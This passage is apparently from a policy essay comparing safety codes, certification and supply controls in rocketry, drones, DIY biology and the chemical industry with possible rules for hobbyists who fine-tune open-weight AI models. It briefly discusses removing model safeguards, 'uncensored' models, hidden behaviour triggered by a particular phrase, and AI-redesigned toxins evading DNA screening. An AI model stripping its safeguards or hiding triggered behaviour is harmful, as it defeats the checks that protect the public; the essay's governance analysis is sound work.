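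Some of the legal rules for drones are easy to check. Either the flyer or an observer within talking distance must be able to see the drone with the naked eye, so anyone can tell that a person flying alone in video goggles is breaking the rule. The usual height limit of 400 feet is just as precise but harder to check, because few people on the ground could tell 380 feet from 450.

Even a precisely worded rule is hard to enforce if other people can't tell whether someone has broken it. The Flite Test Community Association's *Safety Guidelines* include questions for flyers to ask themselves, such as whether they have drunk alcohol in the past eight hours, slept enough or become emotionally upset. A bystander can't check the answers, even to the specific question about alcohol. The questions therefore serve only as advice, though they may still persuade a tired flyer to go home.

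The Academy of Model Aeronautics' *National Model Aircraft Safety Code* (2018) also requires flyers to follow any additional rules of the site they are using. Clubs can therefore supplement the broad national pledges with exact limits based on local details, such as where the car park and neighbours are.

Unlike the DIYbio drafts, these guidelines are overseen by a regulator. In March 2023 the FAA telephoned the president of the FPV Freedom Coalition and asked for new text on night flying and racing. According to the coalition's account in sUAS News' *FPV Freedom Coalition* (2023), it restated the existing law on night flights and copied its scattered racing advice into one section. These edits hardly changed the rules. More usefully, the FPV Freedom Coalition (2023) separates legal requirements from its other guidelines, so a reader can tell which ones are compulsory for every hobbyist.

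### Responsible Care

None of the three hobbies has records good enough to compare people who follow a code with similar people who don't, but the American chemical industry does. Its reputation collapsed in the 1980s, especially after a 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes that every member company had to adopt.

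King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), examined whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program reduced pollution. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. For example, a company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. A board member of the industry association that ran the program called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so.

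The researchers used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that prediction. They then compared the yearly improvement of Responsible Care members with that of other chemical firms.

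Members started out dirtier than other firms in the same line of business, and after 1990 they improved more slowly. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. The study therefore gives no sign that the code helped and only weak evidence that it did harm.

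In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later questioned the method and reached a worse result for the code. They pointed out that the check for fixed differences relied on the few plants whose membership changed and on nearly useless production figures. They used information about each firm's other plants to separate the effect of joining from existing differences between firms that joined and firms that did not. In the final version of their study, published in 2013, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to similar plants outside the programme.

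The industry changed the programme. In 2002 its representative told the Duke Chronicle, the student newspaper at Lenox's university, that the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*). King wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that the industry had also begun to discipline members and that the changes seemed to be helping.

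The best later evidence does not support that hope. Certification by outside auditors became compulsory in 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents across 1,136 facilities. *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), published by the industry's own American Chemistry Council, reports a 6 percent fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017, but without figures for non-members, this doesn't show whether the program caused the fall.

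One possible explanation is that an auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for reducing waste without confirming that its waste has fallen. King and Lenox had argued that a code needs sanctions from "informed outsiders", and their study was possible only because the law required factories to report what they released. A code can still improve an industry's image even if nobody measures its results. Barnett and King observe that several such programmes have benefited their industries even though scholars found no evidence that they limited harmful practices.

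A hobby rocketeer has stronger reasons to obey a code of conduct than a chemical company does, because an accident could hurt the rocketeer or friends nearby, and breaking the code can lead to loss of membership and insurance. Someone who fine-tunes and publishes a model is more like the chemical company, because the harm falls mostly on strangers elsewhere.

### Model cards, acceptable-use policies and licences

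Fine-tuners have no common code of conduct, but the documents attached to a model serve some of the same purposes. A model card is the maker's description of the model, published alongside the weights. Researchers at Google proposed the format in 2019, and Hugging Face later built it into its site. Some developers also publish an acceptable-use policy, which lists forbidden uses such as fraud. A licence sets the legal terms for using, changing and sharing the model.

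Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026, in their International Conference on Machine Learning position paper, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. All but two models had a model card, and 85 percent had an explicit licence. Three-quarters of the cards had some specific safety content, but only 106 models (21.2 percent) had an acceptable-use policy mentioned in the card or licence.

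The quality of the safety content is a bigger problem than the quantity. Many cards warn that the model "may generate harmful content" without saying what anyone tested or under what conditions the safeguards failed, which makes the warning as vague as "Adopt safe practices". Developers also rarely disclose in a standard way which other models produced their training data, so users can't tell where a model's refusal behavior came from. Popular models were no better documented than obscure ones, but documentation did vary by developer. Meta and Google wrote more about safety than Alibaba did for its Qwen models.

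Some of the paper's counts are probably too high. Its keyword search found 256 cards with terms related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. But the list for that category includes any word beginning "capabilit", so a card that mentioned a model's mathematical capabilities would have counted. The sample also consists of the most popular models, many of them from large companies, so it is a poor guide to what hobbyists write.

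Use policies also have a legal weakness. About 61 percent of the models had permissive open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0, which allow anyone to use, modify and redistribute the work for any purpose. If a developer grants those rights but forbids certain uses in a separate policy, the two documents conflict, and Chae and colleagues expect that the licence will often prevail. For example, Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but most Qwen models carry the Apache licence, and their model cards don't mention the policy.

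Other developers write the restrictions into the licence, as Meta does for Llama. This is legally stronger, but open-source licences rest on copyright, and courts have not settled whether model weights qualify for it. American courts are also reluctant to enforce terms that a user could reach only through a link and never agreed to. Even with a valid licence, developers have difficulty seeing how people use the model. A developer who does discover a violation has little to withhold, since Meta, for example, can terminate a Llama user's licence but cannot delete the user's copy of the model.

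Chae and colleagues recommend a standard safety card, common use policies and a version of the Apache licence rewritten for models. They want users to report violations and hubs to delist repeat offenders. They admit that makers have an incentive to report selectively, and that researchers still need to measure whether these measures reduce misuse.

The proposed safety card runs to several pages of boxes and tables. It covers a model's ancestry, training, responses to different kinds of harmful request and known failures. A company could fill it in, but a hobbyist who made a horror-fiction model over a weekend probably won't. One item, a comparison of the model's safety with that of the model it came from, does suit hobbyists well.

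### Three testable rules for fine-tuners

A code for hobbyists could borrow that comparison and leave most of the form behind. Written in the style of the rocket code, three of its clauses might read:

1. I will test my model and the original on the same public set of harmful requests, and publish both refusal rates and the settings I used.
2. I will name the exact version of every model I built on, and state whether I tried to weaken its safeguards.
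3. I will not publish a model that scores more than five percentage points above its original on a public multiple-choice test of dangerous biological knowledge.

Under the refusal-rate rule, a card might report that the original model refused 91 of 100 requests and the new one refused 34. Anyone with a suitable computer can download both models and repeat the test. A hobbyist who weakened the safeguards by accident would often discover it, but standard tests can miss such damage. Publishing a very low refusal rate also advertises the model to people who want one that rarely refuses, though makers often label such models "uncensored" already. Because the rule would not forbid these models, people who resent safeguards might accept it.

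The origin rule is easier to check than it looks. If a hobbyist trained a LoRA adapter and merged it into the weights, another person can subtract the named original from the published model. If the hobbyist named the right original, the difference in each adapted layer is a low-rank product, *BA*. Otherwise, the difference will usually be large and irregular. Compression makes the result less exact, and subtraction can't reveal why someone trained the model, but a false statement about safeguards would be hard to defend if tests showed that the refusal rate had dropped from 91 to 34 percent.

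The knowledge limit is the closest equivalent of the ban on explosive payloads. It needs a margin because test scores are noisy. If two equally able models each get about 60 percent right on separate random samples of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or 2.2 percentage points. Using the same questions for both should reduce it, so a gap of five points is unlikely to be luck. The test must also use questions that the original model doesn't refuse to answer. Otherwise, removing its refusals would raise the score without adding any knowledge, and the limit would in effect ban uncensored models. Most hobbyists' models would pass without special effort, since fine-tuning on a few thousand examples seldom adds much expertise.

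A community could check compliance with these clauses fairly well once someone publishes a model, because everyone can inspect it. Compliance with a typical use policy is harder to check, because almost nobody can see how people use a model. But a person who fine-tunes a model and keeps it private escapes all three clauses. Fine-tuning doesn't depend on a scarce shared resource, so publication is the only regular occasion for a check.

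The community has limited means of enforcing a code. Forum moderators could refuse to promote a model without test results, members could decline to donate computing time to its maker, and a hub could take down its page. These penalties would matter to someone who wants recognition and help from other hobbyists, but not to someone who publishes anonymously and wants neither.

The clauses differ most in the harm that breaking them can cause. If a maker leaves out a refusal rate or names the wrong original model, someone can point out the mistake and the maker can correct the card the same day. If a tester finds that a published model exceeds the knowledge limit, other people may already have copies, which no correction can retrieve. The knowledge test therefore protects people only if the maker runs it before uploading the weights. Nobody else can see at that stage whether the maker has run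 it, whereas a launch officer can read the wind gauge before a rocket's countdown.

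## Training, certification and outside review

In high-power rocketry, other hobbyists test a flyer before she can buy larger motors. They inspect her rocket every time she brings one to an organised launch, in addition to her own pre-launch check.

### One flyer and three certificates

A flyer needs certification to exceed the limits for model rockets. Each of the three levels gives access to stronger motors, which are classed by letter. Under the National Association of Rocketry's *Level 1 HPR Certification Procedures*, a newcomer must be at least 18, join the association and build her own rocket, from a kit or from scratch. She takes it to a launch where two adult members unrelated to her act as judges. One of them must hold Level 1, or a single judge with a higher level is enough.

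The judges inspect the rocket and ask the flyer how she knows it will fly straight. She may have to point out its centre of gravity, where it balances, and its centre of pressure, where the force of the air effectively acts. If the centre of pressure is in front of the centre of gravity, the rocket will tumble. She then flies it on an H or I motor and brings it back for another inspection. She passes if it flew stably, its parachute opened and it could fly again without repairs. The judges must watch the flight in person rather than on video.

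The judges sign a temporary card, and the association emails them to confirm the result before it updates her record. She can now buy H and I motors. If she gave false information, she loses the certification, and judges who gave false information can lose their membership.

Level 2 adds an online exam. According to the National Association of Rocketry's *Level 2 HPR Certification Procedures*, a flyer must correctly answer at least 35 of 40 questions on subjects such as regulations and stability. The questions come from a pool of 100 that the association publishes in a study guide. If she fails, she can immediately try a different version, but after a second failure she must wait a week. Passing therefore shows that she has studied the rules, but is weaker evidence that she can apply them. She then makes another witnessed flight, on a J, K or L motor, and can buy motors in that range.

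Level 3 certification in high-power rocketry covers M, N and O motors. The National Association of Rocketry's *Level 3 HPR Certification* requires a member of a special committee to approve the flyer's detailed plans before building starts. The flyer must photograph parts that will later be hidden, with a ruler or coin for scale, and submit technical data at least five days before the flight. The parachutes need two control systems in case one fails. Two witnesses must inspect and approve the finished rocket. The flyer also needs a log of at least three Level 2 flights, according to the National Association of Rocketry's *High Power Rocketry Certifications*.

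The Tripoli Rocketry Association has a similar process, in which two advisers must approve the design. Under its *Level 3 Certification*, a flight fails if the recovery system malfunctions and the rocket descends faster than planned, even if it lands undamaged. Advisers can't add personal requirements, such as more flying experience, so candidates face the same standard whoever reviews their projects.

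The Tripoli Rocketry Association has also used its reviewers' experience to revise the standard. Its *News Archive* describes a survey of advisers on whether candidates should make more Level 2 flights first, and whether a flight was still safe if the main parachute opened near the top of the flight. Under the current rules, candidates must make three Level 2 flights, and a two-parachute rocket fails if its main parachute opens too early.

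The National Association of Rocketry warns that certification is "not foolproof", because one good flight doesn't guarantee consistent safety. It doesn't retest members. A certification stays valid while the member pays dues, and the association reinstates it on request after a lapse. Clubs may also apply the rules loosely. Stanford SSI's *L1 Certification*, a partly outdated guide for a student rocketry group, says the requirement to join before certifying isn't enforced at launches. How much certification reduces accidents is hard to measure, since almost everyone who legally buys high-power motors has it.

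### One rocket on launch day

Certification covers the flyer, so someone still has to check the rocket. Suppose a certified flyer brings a rocket that weighs four and a half pounds and has an H123 motor, with an average thrust of about 123 newtons. The check-in officer looks at her membership card, confirms that the motor is on the certified list and weighs the rocket. The National Association of Rocketry's *Trained Safety Officer Program* (2012) gives a quick formula for the maximum weight in pounds, which is the average thrust in newtons divided by 25. Her rocket is under the resulting limit of 4.9 pounds, so it should leave the pad fast enough for its fins to keep it straight.

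Most of the inspection requires no instruments. The officer turns the rocket upside down, because a nose cone that slides off under its own weight could also come off in flight. The officer then tries to wiggle the fins and taps them with a heavy coin, listening for the dull thud of layers that have separated. The officer also pushes on the motor to make sure it can't shoot forward through the rocket, tugs on the cord that holds the rocket together under its parachute, and asks the flyer what worries her about the design. Her saying that the rocket has flown before doesn't settle much, since heat and humidity can make a loose joint tight.

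Many faults are quick to fix. A flyer can tighten a nose cone with a strip of tape or loosen it with light sanding. The officer can also reject the rocket outright, and the guidance tells officers not to let a flyer's long drive or entry fee influence them.

A range safety officer then decides whether the rocket can launch. The National Association of Rocketry's *Safety Training for RSO 2013* (2014) says this officer "must just say NO" to an unsafe rocket and warns against "launch fever". It adds that the bigger safety decisions come at check-in, so the association's *NAR on HPR Safety Feb 2017* (2017) advises clubs to put their most experienced people there. Nobody can appeal the officer's decision. Under the safety code of the Tripoli Rocketry Association (2024), even the launch director, who runs the event, can't overrule the officer on safety.

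Federal law supports this arrangement by requiring that an adult at the site have final authority over every high-power flight. The officers are volunteers who learn mainly by practice. The National Association of Rocketry asks trainees to work alongside a mentor, completing 15 check-ins and overseeing 10 launches.

Flights that might go above 100,000 feet are too complicated to assess at the launch site, so a Tripoli Rocketry Association committee reviews them in advance. It declines projects that seem unlikely to come down safely and gives the flyer a chance to fix the problems.

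### The drone safety test

American recreational drone flyers have a much easier test. Congress required a safety test in 2018, and the FAA introduced The Recreational UAS (unmanned aircraft system) Safety Test, or TRUST, in 2021. It is free, online and multiple-choice, with no observed flight, and usually takes less than half an hour. Flyers who pick a wrong answer see an explanation and can correct it, so everyone who finishes gets a certificate. They must show the certificate to the FAA or the police on request, but they don't need it to buy a drone.

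TRUST is essentially a short lesson. It costs little to run and suits a hobby in which many beginners have never met another flyer. A similar lesson could teach hobbyist fine-tuners that harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards, which many of them may not know. TRUST would be the easiest form of certification to copy, but passing an AI version wouldn't show that someone had tested a model or knew how to.

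### Safety committees and outside advice in biology

Community labs can require more than a quiz because their members work on site. At BioCurious, in Silicon Valley, everyone who wants to use the wet lab, including trained biologists, must complete a safety orientation. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) describes a committee there that reviews requests to use organisms outside an approved list and can approve, change or reject an experiment.

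The BioCurious code of conduct, which Mehlman and colleagues reproduce, is stricter than the 2011 DIYbio drafts. Members must tell the lab in advance about every reagent they bring in. They can't take human samples or inject anyone, and genetically modified material must stay in the lab that made it. Most community labs also limit members to Biosafety Level 1, which covers work that poses no significant risk to people or the environment. Mehlman and colleagues found no reports of dangerous lapses in these labs, although a small lab might not publicise one.

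None of this helps a person who works alone in a garage. In January 2013, DIYbio launched Ask a Biosafety Officer, also known as Ask a Biosafety Expert, a website where anyone could put a question to volunteer safety professionals. It later closed because of the cost of liability insurance, which was needed in case bad advice led to an injury.

Mehlman and colleagues proposed a successor in 2023, a community review board modelled partly on the committees that approve research on human subjects. Submitting a project would be voluntary, and experimenters could ask the board to keep it confidential. In return, the board could arrange liability insurance for them. They also hope that courts would presume that an experimenter who followed the board's advice had acted reasonably, unless the plaintiff showed that the experimenter had departed from the approved plan.

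They also want the community to adopt an ethical duty to report rogue experiments, possibly to the FBI. Someone who hears about a dangerous project and keeps quiet is unlikely to face legal consequences, and the movement's safety handbook has no guidance on what to do. But a duty to report is hard to combine with a confidential review board, because the people with risky plans, who would gain the most from expert advice, also have the most reason to fear that the expert will call the authorities. The board would need to explain in advance which projects it would report.

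### How DIY biologists sought advice during the pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, amateurs set up outside review in a hurry. Wexler, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science*, studied Just One Giant Lab (JOGL), an online platform that became the DIY science movement's main meeting place in 2020. They analysed about 1,300 pages of material, much of it from JOGL's public chat channels, and interviewed 31 people.

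Anyone could join and propose a project. Early on, some members talked about swabbing surfaces for the virus, which would have brought it into their labs, and others told them to stop and think. In March, JOGL's chief executive proposed a safety board. By early April its ten members had published 15 pages of guidelines, drawing on a handbook that community labs had nearly finished.

The members disagreed about whether the board should be able to block projects. Some wanted any project without the board's approval to have to leave. Most preferred to give advice, and the members settled on that role, partly because they doubted that the community would accept orders and partly because they had no procedure for violations or appeals. They were also concerned about liability, since a board that approved a project might share the blame if someone got hurt. One safety professional said they had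 refused a researcher outright only four or five times in their career, because there was nearly always a safer way to do the work.

Few people seem to have used the advice. Of 12 project members interviewed, nine knew about the guidelines, but none mentioned using them. Some projects involved only software, and most never got far enough to need biological safety measures. The few that did tended to have experienced leaders who already knew the precautions. Eight of the nine who knew about the guidelines had received small grants from JOGL, which made applicants tick a box to say that they had read the guidelines and would follow them. The three who didn't know about them had received no grant. The sample is tiny, and people who apply for grants may be more diligent anyway, but the box probably helped make people aware of the guidelines.

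JOGL's leaders had more influence over who could use the platform. In late 2020 they held a call with RaDVaC, a group that had published instructions for making and self-administering a COVID-19 vaccine. One participant recalled that JOGL "shut down" the group, while another said JOGL didn't expel it but declined to work with it. RaDVaC then stopped taking part in JOGL's chat. The safety board had been inactive for months and never formally reviewed the vaccine, though two interviewees thought its guidelines had made it easier to say no. Wexler and colleagues point out that a group excluded from a platform may carry on in private.

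### Where a reviewer could meet a fine-tuner

Fine-tuning a model at home includes no step where someone else must check the work. A hobbyist can download a model on Friday evening, train an adapter overnight and use it on Saturday without dealing with anyone. A reviewer can get involved only when the hobbyist wants something from other people.

Outside review can happen earliest when developers rely on shared computing. The r/LocalLLaMA members who donated computing time to WizardVicunaLM could have asked to see the training data first, much as a Level 3 adviser sees the drawings before construction. Grant-makers could do the same. JOGL's experience suggests asking applicants for more than a ticked box, such as a test plan, which would make them at least think about testing.

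Competitions also give reviewers a deadline. Organisers could require entrants to hand over the model, its training data and their test results, and disqualify anyone who refused. This would reach only people who enter competitions, but they are often the people whose methods other hobbyists copy.

Requiring review for publication on a model hub would cover far more people than volunteers could handle. Spending an hour on each of the almost two million models on Hugging Face in 2025 would have kept 1,000 full-time reviewers busy for a year. A hub could instead offer review to makers who ask for it and require it for models trained on biological or hacking data, which it would have to hold back until the review was finished. Makers could avoid the delay by misdescribing their data or using another site.

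### What a volunteer could check in an hour

A reviewer with a good gaming card can repeat the main tests on a small model, such as one with 8 billion weights, in an hour after downloading the model and its original. At around 100 tokens per second, each model can answer 100 harmful requests in under two minutes if the software cuts off every answer at 100 tokens. Reading the 200 answers might take 20 minutes. A multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge takes a few more minutes, and so does subtracting one set of weights from the other to check where the model came from.

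The reviewer could spend the remaining time reading a random sample of the training data and talking to the maker. It would help to ask what worries the maker about the model, as the rocketry officer asks the flyer, because a maker often knows about odd behaviour that no standard test covers. The reviewer should also record the file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents. Any change to the file changes the code, so people who download the model can confirm that they have the version the reviewer tested.

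This review would be easier than a rocket certification in one respect, because reviewers anywhere can run the same tests on the same file and should get nearly the same results. A rocket flight happens only once, so judges have to attend it.

Finding unexpected faults in a model would be much harder. A check-in officer at a rocket launch can feel that a fin is loose, but an hour of testing a model would probably miss harmful behaviour that appears only after a particular phrase. A dishonest maker could also submit one model for review and publish a different one elsewhere.

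A reviewer's legal risk depends partly on what they sign. A volunteer can reasonably state that a particular model file refused 34 of 100 listed requests. But if they declare the model safe, they take on the kind of responsibility that worried JOGL's board. Reporting only test results might make insurance cheaper, though it wouldn't remove the risk of a lawsuit.

### What a certificate could unlock

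A hobbyist could earn a certificate by submitting, say, three models whose published test results a reviewer reproduces. That would be better evidence of skill than a quiz. Clubs and donors could then lend certificate holders computing time with fewer checks, and competitions could admit them to events that involve riskier data. Certificate holders could also become reviewers, as experienced flyers become safety officers.

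These benefits would appeal to hobbyists who already want to work with others, but a person who wants an uncensored model for private use needs none of them.

Developers could also offer early access, which would be more valuable. A developer could let certified hobbyists test a model before publishing the weights, as Z.ai did with its security partners. The hobbyists would find faults that the company's staff might miss, and the developer could still fix them before release. To prevent leaks, the developer could let them use the model on its own servers without handing over the weights. But the privilege would end on release day, and a fine-tuner would have no further use for it until the developer prepared a new model.

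## Control over the supply of motors, DNA, parts and model files

A rocketry certificate matters because dealers can't sell large motors to flyers without one. Suppliers can make a hobby safer by making the hazardous part safer or by refusing to supply it to some people. Motor makers and dealers do both. DNA companies mainly check orders and customers, and drone makers have tried building limits into their drones. For hobbyists who fine-tune models, the suppliers are the developers who release the weights and the model hubs that host them.

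### Why factory-made motors are safer

Hobbyists who made their own rocket motors in the 1950s could burn their hands and face if the fuel caught fire while they were mixing or packing it. A finished motor could also burst at launch, because fuel packed by hand is likely to contain cracks and gaps.

Solid fuel burns only where its surface is exposed, so a crack increases the burning area. The pressure inside the motor is roughly proportional to that area raised to the power 1/(1 − *n*), where *n* describes how strongly pressure speeds up the burning. If *n* is 0.5, the exponent is 2, so a crack that adds 20 percent to the burning area raises the pressure by 44 percent (1.2² = 1.44). That may be enough to split the casing, and a metal casing breaks into sharp fragments.

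Factory production moves propellant mixing to a few sites with proper equipment and trained staff. Factories also make thousands of nearly identical motors, so firing a few gives good evidence about the rest, whereas a hobbyist who test-fires a home-mixed motor uses up the only one of its kind.

*Sport Rocketry*, an old, undated leaflet from the National Association of Rocketry, reports that the flight of a sport rocket has never killed anyone. The association was promoting the hobby, and its definition of a sport rocket requires a commercially made motor, so the record would exclude a teenager killed while mixing fuel. The safety code dates from the same year as factory-made motors and may have helped, but a rule about standing 15 feet from the launch pad can't prevent an explosion in a kitchen. Factory-made motors probably did the most to prevent that kind of accident.

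Home-made motors have not vanished entirely. The Tripoli Rocketry Association lets experienced members fly their own at separate research launches.

### How a motor is certified and who may buy it

The National Fire Protection Association's codes specify how to test a motor before it goes on sale. In this static test, the motor stays fixed to a stand while it burns. Testers record its thrust from ignition to burnout, and check that the casing holds and that the small charge for releasing the parachute fires after the advertised delay. Flyers need these measurements to choose a motor for their rocket and work out how far back to stand.

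According to the National Association of Rocketry's *Laws & Regulations*, only that association and Tripoli can certify motors in most of the country, and each accepts the other's results. California's fire marshal runs a separate programme. A motor doesn't qualify if a private individual made it, if its manufacturer lacks the proper explosives licence, or if the US Department of Transportation hasn't classified it for shipping.

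Who can buy a certified motor depends on its size and construction.

| Motor | Who may buy it under federal rules and the fire codes |
|---|---|
| Up to class F, without a metal casing | Anyone, though some states set a minimum age |
| Class G, or any motor with a metal casing | Adults aged 18 or over |
| Above class G, or with an average thrust above 80 newtons | Adults whom one of the two associations has certified |

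The fire codes on rocketry forbid uncertified people from buying or possessing high-power motors, so a certified friend can't lawfully give them one. The National Association of Rocketry lists 46 states that have adopted the codes, which gives them the force of law there. The association also says it is virtually impossible for a private individual to ship a motor of any size legally.

The system works well because its parts support each other. Manufacturers want certification because flyers can't use uncertified motors at association launches, and flyers keep returning to dealers because every flight uses up a motor. Beginners barely notice the system, since a parent can buy a small motor in a toy shop without joining anything because somebody has already tested it.

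### An order for synthetic DNA

A dealer can tell how powerful a rocket motor is from its label, but a tube of DNA looks the same whether its sequence makes yeast glow or matches a dangerous virus. DNA companies therefore have to check both what the customer is ordering and who the customer is.

Suppose a biologist orders a gene by uploading its sequence, a long string of the letters A, C, G and T. The company checks her name and institution, and whether she appears on government lists of people it may not supply. Software then compares her sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. A match may be innocent, since harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones, so an employee with biological training reviews the order and may ask her what the DNA is for and who oversees safety in her laboratory. If her answers are unsatisfactory, the company refuses the order,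 and in the United States it may also alert the FBI.

The sequence check and the customer check flag different people. A vaccine researcher may order a sequence that the software flags, then easily explain the order and have a university safety committee vouch for her. Someone who wants a jellyfish gene for a home experiment would pass the sequence check but often fail the customer check. Mehlman and colleagues describe how members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, and some other suppliers have agreed to ship only to "valid business locations" and to refuse home addresses and post office boxes.

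Home experimenters have described DNA suppliers that accept an address without verifying that the business exists, so a buyer can invent a company name and have a parcel sent to a private address. These accounts are anecdotal, and there is no count of how often this happens. Suppliers still check the DNA sequence when the name is false, so the loophole is more useful for getting a harmless gene than a dangerous one. Mehlman and colleagues suggest that the government could require suppliers to verify addresses, inspect suppliers and penalise careless ones, or allow sales only to licensed buyers.

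A community lab can give its members a legitimate delivery address. It can also withhold that address, since its safety committee can ask about an experiment before anyone places an order.

Home experimenters may not need to order DNA separately, because companies such as The Odin, in California, sell them kits that include it. A *New Yorker* writer who had done no laboratory work since high school bought a $209 kit and in one weekend made bacteria resistant to the antibiotic streptomycin. The DNA came with the kit, so nobody had to screen an order from her. The experiment added little danger, since such bacteria are already common in American meat. In 2019 California passed a law requiring a warning label on gene therapy kits, but according to *MIT Technology Review*, no product on sale fitted the law's definition.

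Sequence checks have a different weakness, which is that they can miss threats that don't resemble known ones. In 2025 a Microsoft-led team (Wittmann et al.) reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. Software makers then issued patches that caught most of the redesigned versions. A DNA company can use such a patch on its next order, but a developer that finds a similar gap in an open-weight model can fix only its next release.

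### US screening rules after May 2025

American DNA screening began as a voluntary practice, with government guidance from 2010. In 2024 the White House science office published a framework that would have required scientists, as a condition of federal research funding, to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened their orders and customers from spring 2025. The framework would have covered sequences of at least 200 letters at first, and at least 50 from October 2026.

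The rule didn't cover a hobbyist spending her own money. But suppliers also sell to universities, and any that wanted that business would have had to set up a screening system that could check her orders too.

President Trump's executive order of May 5, 2025, on the safety of biological research stopped this process shortly after the framework took effect. It gave the science office 90 days, until that August, to revise or replace the framework, but no replacement had appeared by early 2026. That left screening largely to the suppliers' own policies. The large companies in the consortium had been screening for years before the framework and had reasons to continue, including their reputations. The gap matters more with companies outside the consortium, because customers can try another supplier if one refuses them.

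Benchtop machines that make DNA could further weaken suppliers' control, although most current models make only short strands. The buyer needs a supplier's approval only once, for the machine, instead of for every sequence, so a home DNA printer would be more like a gaming graphics card than a rocket motor.

### Flight limits built into drones

A drone maker can try to control its product after the sale. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer market, did so for about a decade with geofencing, software that compares a drone's satellite position with a map of restricted areas. The software prevented drones from taking off beside a major airport and stopped those in flight at the edge of a restricted area. Pilots with permission to fly in a restricted area could ask DJI to unlock it.

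In January 2025 DJI replaced its geofencing barriers in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss, after making a similar change in much of Europe the year before. It argued that pilots should be responsible for where they fly, that regulators now had better ways to identify drones, and that the FAA had never required geofencing. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, objected publicly, saying there was substantial evidence that geofencing had helped aviation safety. Its effect on safety is hard to measure because flights that the software prevents don't produce accident reports.

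DJI's limits never applied to most home-built drones. The open-source autopilots ArduPilot and PX4 also have geofences, but the builder sets the boundary and can switch it off. These geofences help a careful pilot avoid losing a drone over a lake, but they don't stop someone determined to fly near a runway.

Users can remove the safeguards in an open-weight model, just as someone who builds a drone can remove its geofence. The safeguards still prevent some accidental harm, because many users never try to remove them. DJI kept more control than a model developer has, because it could send new software to drones it had already sold. That control also let DJI withdraw a safety feature from a whole country at once, which it was free to do because the feature was voluntary.

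### American restrictions on foreign parts

Home builders still need physical parts, and most come from abroad. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, stopped approving new foreign-made drones and critical drone parts. Most electronic devices need its approval before anyone can import or sell them, so refusing approval works as an import ban. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) lists flight controllers, navigation systems, motors and batteries among the critical parts. The FCC cites spying, attacks on crowds and dependence on foreign factories as its reasons, and hobby accidents played no part in the decision.

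The ban has several exceptions. Importers can keep selling models that the FCC approved before the ban, but a new variant needs new approval (Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026)). In January the FCC exempted drones and parts that the Pentagon had vetted, along with American-made ones whose domestic components exceed 65 percent of the total cost (FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Exemption of Certain Uncrewed Aircraft* (2026)). The FCC (2026) later extended both exemptions to January 1, 2028. It also let in new Chinese toy drones (Shepardson's *US agency removes Chinese toy drones from import ban list* (2026)). These exceptions do little to help a builder who wants a newly designed Chinese flight controller.

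Joshua Bardwell, a well-known teacher of first-person-view flying, doubted that the ban would affect home builders much. DroneXL (2025) reports his argument that motors and simple batteries never needed the FCC's approval because they don't transmit radio signals. The FCC has since confirmed this for generic batteries, according to DroneLife. Bardwell also said that customs officers can easily spot a finished drone but will struggle to police small parcels of parts. He added that many makers of a popular kind of radio receiver already skipped certification, and nobody had stopped them.

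He worried more that American shops would stop importing parts because they couldn't tell what was legal. Builders would then order directly from Chinese sites such as AliExpress, taking business from the sellers that American regulators can most easily supervise.

Olaf Hichwa, a drone racer and co-founder of the military drone maker Neros, was more pessimistic about the hobby. "My drones will probably get worse and harder to buy," he told NBC, as quoted in DroneXL's *FCC drone ban guarantees higher prices* (2026). His admission is more credible because his company stands to gain from a ban on foreign competitors.

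Builders also face higher prices. In August 2026, President Trump announced tariffs on imported drones and parts (White House, *Adjusting Imports of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Unmanned Aircraft Systems Components*, 2026). The rate is 100 percent for drones that weigh more than 25 kilograms or have thermal cameras, and for some of their critical parts. Many smaller drones and other parts are taxed at 25 percent (Thompson Hine, *President Trump Announces Section 232 Tariffs on Imports of Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, 2026). Most of the tariffs began on September 3, and some on parts follow in February 2027 (McNabb, *White House Imposes New Tariffs on Imported Drones and Components*, 2026).

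Another FCC rule took effect on October 13. It bars some devices containing chips from companies that the FCC names as security risks, whoever makes the finished device. The law firm Wiley notes in its *Covered List Roundup* that no central list shows all the companies whose chips trigger the ban. This could make compliance difficult for a small parts maker.

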